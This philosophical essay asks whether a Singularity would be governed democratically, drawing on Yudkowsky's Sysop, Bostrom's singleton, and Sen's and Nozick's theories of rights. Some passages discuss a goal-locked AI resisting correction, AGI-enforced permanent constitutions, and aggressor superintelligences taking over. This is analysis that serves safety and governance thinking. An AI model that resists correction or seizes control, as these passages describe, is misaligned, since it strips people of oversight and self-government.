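# Would a Singularity Be Governed Democratically? Global Democracy, Individual Rights and the Role of a Friendly AI

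## What does it mean to ask whether a Singularity would be democratic?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical change in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms the world faster than people can follow. Asking whether it would be democratic means asking who would hold power afterwards. If machines far more capable than people come to hold most of that power, or give it to whoever controls them, someone or something has to settle which matters all people decide together and which ones each person decides alone. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the oldest detailed proposals for settling this in 2001 and 2004. They depend on a much older question in political philosophy about the limits of majority rule.

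The word "Singularity" owes its usual sense to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which the mathematician and novelist wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge argued that if people create something more intelligent than themselves, it will do research faster than they did, including research on how to create intelligent things, so each successor will take less time to create. He counted four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer, a large network, a person linked so closely to a computer that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, faster progress would produce only a glut of new technology. The Singularity is a political problem because people would no longer be the most intelligent parties to the decisions that affect them.

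The question has recently moved beyond futurist circles. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the world was in the singularity, though he described one long exponential curve with no single tipping point. That is a weaker claim than Vinge's. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. These are the opinions of people with a stake in the matter. But the Fund's members are governments, and a government that takes the claim even half seriously has to ask who will decide what, and by what right.

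The machine itself is usually called a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined this as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no single person can, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as an intellect. By the same reasoning, an electorate is not a superintelligence, however much its members collectively know.

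Yudkowsky called a superintelligence worth having "friendly AI"; most researchers now say "aligned AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features such a mind would need, and a companion article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. This definition doesn't require the AI to get anyone's permission, so a friendly AI could rule as a benevolent autocrat. Democratic control wouldn't guarantee a friendly AI either, since a world parliament could vote to build one that ruins everybody.

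### One agency at the top

Many of the arguments assume that a single power ends up in charge. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

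A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. He also allowed for a singleton with no government, only a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another. A singleton could contain any number of independent people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and they or their elected representatives could choose its goals. A superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. Yudkowsky had imagined something similar in 2001, which he called the Sysop.

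So the arrival of a singleton would not settle whether the world was governed democratically. If anything, global democracy needs a singleton, because a vote of all humanity would be little more than a petition if nobody could enforce it against an unwilling great power, and an institution that could enforce it would come very close to Bostrom's definition. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. But he also calls the question open, and a trend among human societies is fairly weak evidence about a world that humans no longer run.

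### What a town votes on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines its subject as a method of collective decision-making in which the participants are equal, in some way, at an essential stage. "Collective" means that the decision is made for a group and is meant to bind all its members. The group may be a family, a firm, a state or a global organisation, so the definition can also apply to all of humanity. Global democracy would then be collective decision-making by all the people of the world, each with an equal say. That equality may consist only of one vote each, or it may extend to the debate before the vote. The definition leaves open whether democracy is desirable in any particular case.

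Suppose a town votes on whether to build a bridge. The whole town either gets the bridge or doesn't, and if it is built, residents who voted against it still have to help pay for it. The town could also hold a vote on its residents' religion, with the same equal procedure and a result that binds everyone. It doesn't, because of a prior decision that each resident makes this choice, whatever the majority prefers. Such a protection is an individual right. An allocation of decisions is the whole division of matters between those the town decides and those each resident decides.

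A real dispute of this sort reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). In January 1942 the state's Board of Education had ordered every public school pupil to salute the flag. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they read the Book of Exodus as forbidding it, and schools expelled their children. State law then counted the expelled children as unlawfully absent, so their parents risked a fine of up to $50 and thirty days in jail. The Court observed that a pupil who refused to salute did not interfere with anyone else's freedom to do so, and that the only conflict was between authority and the individual. It struck down the rule, and its ruling did not depend on whether a refusal was religious. The Court wrote that freedom of worship and other fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome ..."

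Unelected judges drew that line by interpreting a constitution that earlier generations had adopted. Somebody decides who makes which decisions, and that choice can also be more or less democratic.

### Building, founding and governing

A Singularity could be called democratic if people had an equal say in whether and how anyone built a superintelligence, in the first rules of the world after it, or in what happens from day to day under those rules. Discussions often don't separate these three senses, though a Singularity can be democratic in one and not in another. Suppose a company secretly builds a superintelligence and sets it to carry out whatever the world's people vote for. Daily government would be fully democratic, but nobody outside the company would have had a say in the building or the rules. If all of humanity instead voted, after long debate, to build a wise machine and obey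 it forever, everyone would have had a say in the building and the rules, but nobody would have a say in anything after that.

Vinge doubted that people had much choice about whether to build superintelligence. He argued that even if every government understood and feared the threat, each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. If he is right, a global vote against superintelligence would bind only those willing to lose the race. He did think people were free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. In 2003, Bostrom treated the timing as a real choice. He favoured building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then help with other dangers such as war with advanced nanotechnology. He weighed risks that everyone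 would run, but did not discuss whether everyone had agreed to run them.

The designers' power is greatest over the first rules. Bostrom wrote that they would specify the machine's original motivations, and he warned that they might make it serve a small group, such as themselves or whoever commissioned it. He argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits.

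People could receive a share of the benefits without having a vote, however. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines whether the values an AI follows should be chosen by the people it affects or by experts. One argument for letting the affected people choose is that the AI would then behave in ways that are better for them, but the paper points out that defenders of this argument still have to show that it would. Another is that a democratic procedure is better at finding the correct answer, which assumes that moral questions have correct answers. Other arguments do not depend on results, for instance that people simply have a claim to a say in what governs them. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, avoids a vote and would have the AI work out what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more and thought faster.

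The first rules also determine how later votes work. *The Calculus of Consent*, by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, offers a way to choose a voting threshold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, each person adds up two costs. External costs are those that others can impose on her without her consent, and they fall to zero as the procedure approaches unanimity, because she could then veto anything. Decision costs are the time and effort spent bargaining, which grow extremely large near unanimity. She prefers the threshold that minimises the sum, which is near majority rule but not necessarily at it. A superintelligent go-between might make bargaining quick and easy, which by this reasoning would move the best threshold towards unanimity. But the method yields agreement only if people are so unsure of their long-run fates that their interests roughly coincide,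 and whoever is about to switch on a superintelligence is not unsure in that way.

Bostrom concluded that people could leave many decisions to a superintelligence, because he expected it to answer questions of policy more accurately than they could, and questions of ethics too, so far as these have right answers that reasoning can reach. Political philosophers, however, distinguish the ability to rule well from the right to rule, which they call legitimacy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this distinction to superintelligent rulers. It draws partly on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. A machine might weigh everybody's interests equally and still fail this requirement, because nobody could follow its reasoning well enough to see that it had done so.

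### Why a superintelligence changes the problem

Every constitution allocates decisions, but human constitutions are enforced imperfectly. Officials ignore some violations, and people who disobey sometimes turn out to have been right. In June 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a compulsory flag salute in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*, and West Virginia's Board of Education then required the salute in a resolution that took much of its language from the opinion. Three years later the Court overruled itself. This correction was possible because some families kept refusing even when their children were expelled, and because the Court could change its mind. If an enforcer had been able to guarantee that every child saluted, there would have been no expelled children to bring the case.

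A superintelligence could be such an enforcer. Vinge raised a smaller version of this problem in 1993, when he remarked that software for helping teams work together would, in politics, simply enforce the power of the people who made the rules. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill summarises a longer paper, describes how an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what human minds do) could enforce a constitution. Decision-makers write the constitution, align the AGI to understand and enforce it, and give it the power to do so. They store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all. When newer systems take over the work, the decision-makers reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to Americans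 conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, asking them what the Constitution meant, and treating the answer as decisive. Such a system would protect a bad rule as well as it would protect a right against any mob or official.

Human politics has other ways of recovering from bad rules. Rivals overtake or invade a state that ruins itself, some of its people emigrate, and a better-run neighbour serves as a model for reform. Bostrom lists these and observes that none of them would operate in a bad singleton, so if it goes wrong, a whole civilisation goes wrong. As insurance, he suggests that a good singleton keep a variety of societies inside it. One reader of MacAskill's piece objected that several AI-run institutions with conflicting values might go on competing, so nothing need become permanent. The piece offers a partial answer, that each power could hold what it started with if defence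 becomes permanently easier than attack. Whether or not lock-in is likely, the worry is strongest where a single system is in control.

How long a mistake would last also depends on how engineers build the machine's goals. Bostrom argued that an AI with a clear top goal would not give it up, because it would judge any new goal by its current one and see the change as a loss. He meant this as reassurance that a friendly AI would stay friendly, but an AI with a subtly wrong goal would keep it for the same reason. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose absolute, supreme goal is to paint cars green. When the factory needs red cars, the AI resists the change, because its future self would paint fewer cars green. The article's remedy is an AI that treats its goals as its best estimate of what people intended, so that a correction counts as new information about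 those goals.

If engineers can manage that, a wrong first allocation of decisions could be corrected later. In the 2001 article, though, the programmers supply the corrections. A democratic version would have to accept them from everyone, and it would need a way to distinguish between a public that has found an error in its founding rules and a majority that is just impatient with somebody's rights.

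## Which decisions should be made by everyone, and which by each person?

To judge whether a majority has violated someone's rights, we need an account of which matters the majority may decide. The best-known account is the harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Under it, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and her own good is not a sufficient reason. A town should therefore leave a resident's religion alone, since her prayers don't harm her neighbours, but it may stop her from dumping dye into the river they drink from.

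It is hard to decide what counts as "harm". If the neighbours' sincere distress at a person's religion counts, hardly anything stays private. Hillinger and Lapham, two critics of the economist Amartya Sen, came close to accepting this. They held that once one person's choices affect other people's welfare, "there is no general presumption in favour of freedom of individual choice." Sen (1971), in his reply to critics of *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that such a liberalism would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. The typical liberal problem, he wrote, arises when someone wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view, and others (perhaps everybody else) think she shouldn't.

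To use Mill's harm principle to limit collective power, a defender has to leave out mere distress and then decide which other setbacks count as harm. A new shop that ruins an old one can do more damage than most thefts, yet few people think the town should vote on who may open a shop. The principle is also little help with a matter like the town's bridge. Neither building it nor going without it harms anybody in the ordinary sense, but the residents still have to decide together, and the principle doesn't show how to share that power among them.

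### Who should have a say, and how much

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. That seems to explain why a town votes on its own bridge and the rest of the country doesn't. But suppose some ferrymen in the next town would lose their trade only if the bridge were built. Then nobody knows whom the decision affects until after the vote, and the result depends on who took part. In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed solving this problem by extending the principle to everyone whom a decision might affect, whichever way it went. Since almost any public body might decide almost anything, nearly everyone in the world would then get a vote on nearly everything.

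*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's wide reading as the only coherent one but concludes that it defeats the principle's original purpose. Theorists wanted the principle to draw the boundaries between electorates, and there are no boundaries if everyone belongs to every electorate. The paper also questions whether people who earn a say through their interests should all get an equal say. A ferryman about to lose his living and a tourist who crosses once a year both have an interest in the bridge, but the ferryman has more at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, describes two camps, one favouring an equal chance to take part and the other favouring influence in proportion to stakes. He writes that the second view seems to fit better if democracy is a method of adding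 up interests.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that each person's power in a decision should be proportional to her stake, meaning how much the options differ in their effect on her interests. By interests they mean how well her life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue doesn't earn anyone extra votes. Equal voting is the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. A right is the opposite case, in which only one person has a stake, as with her thoughts or her physical integrity, and so gets all the power. A majority that tells her what to believe therefore violates the same principle that entitles it to vote on building a bridge. Local people should decide local matters for the same reason. Because many issues now have worldwide consequences, Brighouse and Fleurbaey also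 favour some kind of world government.

They also turn the idea into a voting rule. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x. Her vote between options x and y has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a function that can count a gain for more when it goes to someone worse off. If everyone votes for the option that serves her own interests better, x beats y exactly when the gains to those who do better under x, measured by f, outweigh the losses to those who do worse. This is the same as saying that the sum of f(I) over the whole population is higher under x. Because the rule ranks options by this sum, it can't produce the cycles that are possible under equal votes, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

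Suppose, ignoring f for simplicity, that a town of 100 people votes on a road. Sixty residents would each gain one unit from shorter journeys, and forty would each lose three units from noise outside their windows. The road wins 60 to 40 if votes are equal, but loses 120 to 60 if they are weighted. The total of everyone's interests is 60 units higher without the road.

However, someone has to measure the stakes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey say requires a theory of justice. People who disagree about justice will therefore disagree about how many votes each person has. The rule also needs new weights for every pair of options. Once the weights are set, people have no reason to vote insincerely, but they have good reason to exaggerate their stakes beforehand. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't claim to offer a method ready for use, only a general direction, which seems better than giving everyone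 an equal vote on everything.

One argument for voting even when the stakes are known is that a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, not which option she prefers. Officials may know that a road matters a great deal to forty households and still have to ask whether those households want it. A superintelligence that was good enough at predicting preferences would make this argument much weaker. It would not remove another reason for voting, that people have an interest in conducting their own lives and in having others recognise them as able to.

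### Should people vote on their own rights?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive both votes and rights from stakes, so in their theory the two don't clash. Many theorists do see a tension and propose entrenching some rights, which means making them hard for later majorities to remove. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended placing some claims beyond majority control, while Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher from New Zealand, defended letting people vote on what their rights are.

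The case for entrenching rights is that the majority is a party to disputes over them. Most West Virginians in 1942 had no religious objection to saluting a flag, so a rule that made every pupil salute did not burden them. If that majority also decides whether the rule goes too far, it is judging its own case. And a right that lasts only while most people agree with it does not protect the unpopular people who need it.

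Opponents reply that people disagree honestly about which rights there are and what they cover. For example, they disagree about whether a right to life protects a foetus and whether free speech includes spending money on elections. Someone has to settle such questions, and entrenchment usually leaves them to judges, who decide by voting. In the flag cases, the Supreme Court voted eight to one for the compulsory salute and then six to three against it. So the choice whether to entrench rights is partly a choice about whose votes count. Anyone who thinks equal respect gives each resident a vote on the bridge needs to explain why it doesn't give her one on much more important questions.

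A vote has authority only if people can speak freely beforehand, cast their ballots and oppose the government without going to prison. A majority that abolishes those freedoms destroys the source of its own authority. This is a good argument for entrenching political rights, but a weaker one for protecting a person's religion or her control over her own body, since a society could restrict both and still hold fair elections.

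Economists have asked whether a society could choose its own rights coherently. Suzumura studied procedures based on people's evaluations of both systems of rights and outcomes. He identified necessary and sufficient conditions for such a procedure to produce rational choices and still assign everyone some minimal rights. Waldron's position is therefore formally possible, but only where those conditions hold.

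A constitution could also entrench a right for a fixed term and then reopen the question, which is a middle option between permanent rights and rights that any vote can remove. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar time limit in its six levels of democratic control over decisions about AI. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 3, the public's decisions are binding within a stated scope, which can include a time limit such as two years. Level 5 is the only level at which the democratic system also decides when and how democratic processes apply, through checks and balances. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels is risky when the process is poor, because the public may bind itself to a badly made decision.

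A majority's verdict on rights deserves more suspicion when the majority has little at stake. If a rule burdens a few people heavily and most people not at all, as the flag salute did, the majority has little reason to think hard about it, and the case for entrenching the right is strong. When a disputed right imposes large burdens on everyone, a court has a weaker claim to settle the question for them.

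### When everybody agrees and a right stands in the way

Both sides of that dispute assume that the threat to rights comes from majorities. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that rights can conflict even with what everybody wants.

Suppose a company can upload people, which means scanning a person's brain and running the person on a computer, and it has one place left. In option x Ann uploads, in option y Ben uploads, and in option z neither does. Ann thinks uploading is a mistake, so she likes z best. But she thinks Ben would cope with it far worse than she would, so she prefers x to y. Ben is enthusiastic about uploading. He would most like Ann to get over her fears and take the place, but he would rather take it himself than see it go unused.

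- Ann's ranking is z, x, y.
- Ben's ranking is x, y, z.

Options x and z differ only in whether Ann uploads. She doesn't want to, so if the choice is hers by right, society has to rank z above x. Options y and z differ only in whether Ben uploads. He wants to, so by the same right society has to rank y above z. Both of them prefer x to y. Under what economists call the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if everybody does, so it has to rank x above y. The ranking is therefore circular, with x above y, y above z, and z above x. If society picks x, it uploads Ann against her will. If it picks z, it stops Ben from doing something that is his own business. If it picks y, both of them would rather have had x.

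Sen's general result is that no rule for making social choices can meet three conditions together: working for any rankings people happen to have, respecting unanimous preferences, and letting at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options. Because the rule must work for any rankings, one set of rankings that defeats it is enough to prove the result. Ann and Ben's rankings are such a set for the case where the two pairs share an option, as theirs share z. For pairs that share no option, a circle arises if Ann's right puts p above q, Ben's right puts r above s, and both prefer q to r and s to p. Then p ranks above q, q above r, r above s, and s above p.

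The problem arises because Ann and Ben have preferences about each other's lives, so it would remain even if there were places for everyone. Suppose the company has a second place, and Ann wants to stay out but cares more about keeping Ben out, while Ben wants to go in but cares more about getting Ann in. If each exercises the right to choose, Ann stays out and Ben uploads, though both would have preferred that Ann upload and Ben stay out.

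They may not even agree on what uploading is, since Ann might call it dying and Ben might call it moving house. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even when the theory allows for such differences of perspective, which some theorists had hoped would soften it. Republican theories in the tradition of the philosopher Philip Pettit define freedom differently, but *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that their definition, written formally, is very similar to Sen's condition and open to a version of the same paradox.

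Weighted voting has the same problem. Suppose uploading would set Ann back by ten units and benefit Ben by five, and neither gains or loses from what the other does. Then only Ann has a stake in x against z, and only Ben has a stake in y against z, so each decides that choice alone. Both have a stake in x against y, and both vote for x, so the circle returns. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem excludes the circle only by assuming that people vote for their own interests, but in x against y both vote against theirs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey considered voters who care about the social good, and expected no harm because such votes would mostly add to the majority for good options. Votes meant to improve one particular neighbour are less likely to help in this way.

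Rights can also conflict with each other when nobody appeals to unanimity. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed this out, as Mezzetti (1987) recounts in *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights*. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose the colour of their own virtual body. Ann wants to look different from Ben, and Ben wants to look the same as Ann. If both are blue, respecting Ann's right means she turns red. Respecting Ben's right then means he turns red too, so Ann should turn blue, and so on forever. Gibbard's remedy was to give force only to unconditional preferences, those a person holds whatever the others do.

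### Rights as limits, and rights for sale

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick wrote that "Rights do not determine a social ordering"; they exclude some options and fix others, and society then chooses among whatever is left. On this view, Ann's right lets her decide whether she uploads, but doesn't require society to rank z above x. She declines, which removes x, and Ben then takes the place, which removes z. Only y remains, so society has nothing to rank and no circle arises.

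This fits Nozick's wider view that rights are constraints on what anyone may do, never goals to balance against other goals. Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate it with a sheriff who may not kill an innocent man even to save a larger number of innocent people. This view removes Sen's contradiction, but the outcome is y, and both Ann and Ben would have preferred x. Mezzetti points out more generally that Nozick's scheme allows outcomes that everyone would like to change, and Nozick accepts them because they came about under the right rules. Ungureanu argues that Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights.

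Mezzetti also worked out when the scheme gives good results. He describes a society as a list of features, with one for each person, which that person chooses, and one for the public, which is chosen collectively. For this to work, every combination of features has to be possible, and what each person wants for her own feature must not depend on anyone else's. If nobody's welfare depends on other people's personal features either, the result can be one that no change would improve for everybody. He compares this to an ideal competitive market without side effects. Real markets fail in many ways, which he thinks raises serious doubts about whether Nozick's system is acceptable, given its consequences.

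The single upload place violates the first requirement, because Ann and Ben can't both have it. This caused no problem in the example only because Ann didn't want to upload. If she had, both would have had a right to upload, and someone would have had to assign the place before either could use it. How many places to build, and who gets them when there are too few, are public features in Mezzetti's sense, even though each upload is a personal one.

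Gibbard's other reply was that people can waive their rights. Ann can see that if she insists on z, Ben will upload and she will end up with y, which she likes less than x. So she has a reason to agree to upload if he doesn't, which gives both of them an outcome they prefer. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* says that Gibbard, and later the economist Blau, weakened the notion of a right enough to make it compatible with the Pareto principle. It offers its own weakened versions but admits that they have deficiencies too, so one has to judge which deficiencies do the least damage.

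The deal needs someone to enforce it because once Ben is safely out, Ann would rather stay out too. In the version with two places, Ben also does better by breaking his promise and joining Ann once she has uploaded. A court that awards damages might hold two people to an agreement about money, but here it would have to put a frightened woman in a scanner because she had once agreed to it. A superintelligent enforcer could certainly do this, which is a reason to decide in advance which promises it should enforce. Waivers also reward bluffing. If Ben knows how much his uploading would upset Ann, he can pretend to want it and demand something in return for staying out.

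Sen's own solution, as Mezzetti reports it, was for people to ask that some of their preferences not count. Ben may still wish that Ann would upload but agree that his wish is no basis for a public decision about her. Then x no longer has unanimous support, and y can be the outcome without anyone overruling a preference that its holder wanted to count. This works only for people with that much self-restraint. One could also apply the unanimity test earlier, to the choice of a code of rights, and then accept what people do under it. Ann and Ben might well agree on a code that leaves each in charge of their own body, even knowing that it will sometimes lead to results they both regret.

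Nozick's reply seems the best starting point for choices that are hard to reverse, because it never lets other people's wishes about Ann bind her. For smaller matters that people can undo, waivers recover much of what his scheme gives up. Mezzetti doubts that either rights or unanimity should always take priority. That leaves a lot to judgement, but no one has found a formula that avoids it, and Sen's theorem is a reason not to expect one.

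### Six contested decisions

Most existing rights cover choices that barely affect other people, and they work because the limits of human life keep the effects small. A person can alter her own mind only so much and can have only so many children. Much of the technology that people expect from a superintelligence would remove such limits. The table applies the principles to six decisions that would then arise.

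| Decision | Does it harm others? | Whom does it affect? | Power in proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one's own mind | No, unless the change makes her dangerous | Mostly herself, and to some extent her family and colleagues | Nearly all hers |
| Copying oneself | A single copy does little; vast numbers crowd others out | The copies, and everyone who shares resources with them | Hers at first, with a growing share for the public as numbers rise |
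| Creating new minds | It can, if the new mind suffers | Above all the new mind, which cannot yet speak for itself | Shared between the creator and a trustee for the new mind |
| Claiming resources in space | Not visibly, if nobody else is using them | Everyone who might have used them, including future people | Spread widely, since nearly everyone loses an opportunity |
| Holding dangerous technology | Not until someone misuses it | Everyone within its reach | Mostly with those at risk |
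| Amending the basic rules | It depends on the amendment | Everyone who will live under the rules | Roughly equal, with more for anyone about to lose a right |

Altering one's own mind seems the clearest case of a private choice, except when the change removes a person's concern for others or her ability to refuse an order. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that voluntary entry can justify unlimited subordination, because people often consent out of poverty or under social pressure, and leaving can be very hard. An employee who edits her own loyalty to please her employer gives up more than she could under any ordinary contract, since afterwards she may not want to leave. If millions of people adjusted their minds to favour one party, their personal choices would also together decide who governs.

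Copying becomes more of a public issue as the number of copies grows. One extra copy of Ann is roughly as much of a public issue as one extra child. But a digital mind that doubled its numbers every day would pass a billion copies in thirty days, and every copy would need computing power. One possible rule would let Ann decide whether to copy herself but require her to support the copies from her own share of resources. The public would then have a say only over the size of the shares. But each copy is someone with a life at stake from the moment it starts running, and under this rule it would start out poorer because of a decision it had no part in. Whether each copy should also get a vote is a separate problem.

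Creating a new mind, including by having a child, has never been a wholly private act, because the one with the most at stake doesn't exist when the decision is made. If someone cannot represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give that person's share of power to the trustee most likely to take correct account of the person's interests. They trust parents with a child's short-term interests but see no special reason to trust them with the child's long-term political interests. A company that makes digital minds for sale would be a much worse trustee than most parents. New technology adds the possibility of creating minds on a larger scale and in secret, and of treating them cruelly in private virtual worlds that nobody outside can see.

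Whether someone can fairly claim part of space depends on where property comes from. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people already have claims on things when they come into the world, because somebody made them from materials they had bought or contracted for. He criticized theories of fair shares for treating objects as if they had appeared from nowhere, but allowed that such theories might be useful for objects that really had. An untouched asteroid is close to being such an object. As long as ships are slow and expensive, someone who mines one asteroid leaves plenty for others. But if self-copying machines let the first to arrive take nearly everything within reach, the claim becomes a decision about everyone's future, and there is a good case for humanity to settle the first division together.

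However, an equal division wouldn't stay equal. Nozick imagines that people start with whatever distribution the reader thinks just, and that a million of them buy tickets to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who gets twenty-five cents from each ticket and ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick asks who can complain if everyone was entitled to their money and gave it willingly. The same could happen with shares in the asteroid belt. A vote on the first division therefore doesn't settle whether people may vote again once trade has left a few owners with most of the belt. The argument for a second vote is stronger here than in Nozick's example, because someone who owned most of the accessible matter could set the terms on which everyone else lived.

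If the harm principle applies only once harm has occurred, it comes too late for dangerous technology. Suppose a million people each own a device that could start a pandemic, and each has, independently, a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent, even though each owner is almost certainly harmless. The right thing to assess is therefore the general permission to own the devices, and everyone they could harm has a stake in that. By the same reasoning, keeping a kitchen knife stays a private matter, because a careless or malicious owner can do only limited harm with it.

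An amendment to the basic rules always affects more than one person, and usually everyone has a comparable stake, which supports equal votes. But if an amendment would take a right from a small group, giving people power in proportion to their stakes would give that group more weight than its numbers, and in the extreme case something close to a veto. Some people with a stake cannot vote because they have not been born. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the whole present electorate represent them, since designing institutions on the assumption that people have no moral concern for future generations would be insulting and might make the assumption true. That is reasonable for taxes or pensions, which the next generation can change. It's harder to accept for an amendment that a superintelligence would enforce permanently, because the present electorate would be representing the same people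 whose choices it was taking away.

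## Could a superintelligence enforce rights and leave the rest to individuals?

Leaving the public very little to decide would avoid most of these disputes. A superintelligence would protect a short list of rights, and each person would decide everything else for herself. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky called his version of this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer.

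### An operating system for matter

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence, the Sysop, that would control what people could do with physical matter, much as an operating system controls what programs can do with a computer's hardware. An operating system blocks a program that tries to overwrite another program's memory. The Sysop would work throughout the solar system at first, and later wherever people settled. A man who hated interference could do whatever he liked with the mass he controlled, and might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of that mass into a laser aimed at your house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that a system could be all-powerful without being intrusive.

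Communities could set their own rules on top of this common layer, using what Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins". One community might be a monastery and another a kingdom with a real king, but nobody could write a skin that let its owner create another sentient being and abuse it. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this patchwork, because he thought it was not strange enough to be real, but he expected the underlying protection to work either way.

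He also sketched how the change might happen. A friendly AI would develop nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) as fast as it could, build the Sysop or become it, and spread the Sysop's machinery over the Earth. Everyone alive could then choose to upload and receive a share of the solar system, or to stay on Earth, either permanently or while they decided. Neither choice would let them opt out of the Sysop, which would also keep a presence on Earth to stop anyone there from absorbing other residents or building an AI on a home computer and tormenting it.

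### Why a single enforcer?

Yudkowsky developed his case by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads who live in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of citizens or more. No one rules all the polises, yet there is peace among them, and Yudkowsky thought Egan had not addressed why.

Suppose each new superintelligence runs its own polis by its own idea of what is good. Most are decent, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it takes over everyone whom another superintelligence isn't already defending. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each newcomer independently had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among n newcomers would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at the 69th newcomer and reaches about 95 per cent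 by the 300th.

The conclusion depends on the risk from each newcomer staying at roughly 1 per cent. If the risk halved with each newcomer, because the existing superintelligences improved at vetting new ones, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. But a group that vets every newcomer and can stop the ones it rejects is acting as a single enforcer on the most important matter.

The argument also assumes that an aggressor would do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann favour decentralised safeguards. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they quote Sam Altman's view that many AIs would contain the occasional bad one, much as most people being good protects everyone from "Dr. Evil". They argue that anyone able to give the first AGI the right goal could instead stop it from taking over and help spread such systems among many owners who check one another. They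 see a takeover by a single AGI as a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

If coalitions usually defeat aggressors, many superintelligences are safer than one, because a badly made Sysop would have no rivals to stop it. If a lone aggressor usually wins, it is safer to create only one, because each additional superintelligence is another chance of producing an aggressor. Which case holds depends largely on whether attack or defence is stronger at the limit of technology, and Yudkowsky said either was possible.

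However, Peterson and colleagues also want a monopoly of force. They describe an "active shield", an idea from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, in which a network of machines watches for attacks with advanced nanotechnology and the machines check each other for faults. Once in place, the shield would enforce rules of voluntary dealing and act physically against any machine in the network that malfunctioned. This is close to a Sysop made of many parts, with the important difference that more parts would have to fail before it became a tyranny. But somebody has to build it, and they admit there is no simple answer to the problem that whoever is ready first may be tempted to strike first, if only out of fear that a rival will.

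Yudkowsky's other argument applies if defence is stronger than attack. Every polis is then safe from invasion, so nobody outside can stop one whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds. This seems to me the better argument for a Sysop, because it requires only one cruel ruler, who need not be able to defeat anyone, and because better defences make the problem worse. It should also persuade people who want very few limits on freedom. Even Mill's harm principle allows society to stop someone from torturing others, and a created mind that can suffer is one of those others, whoever owns the computer it runs on.

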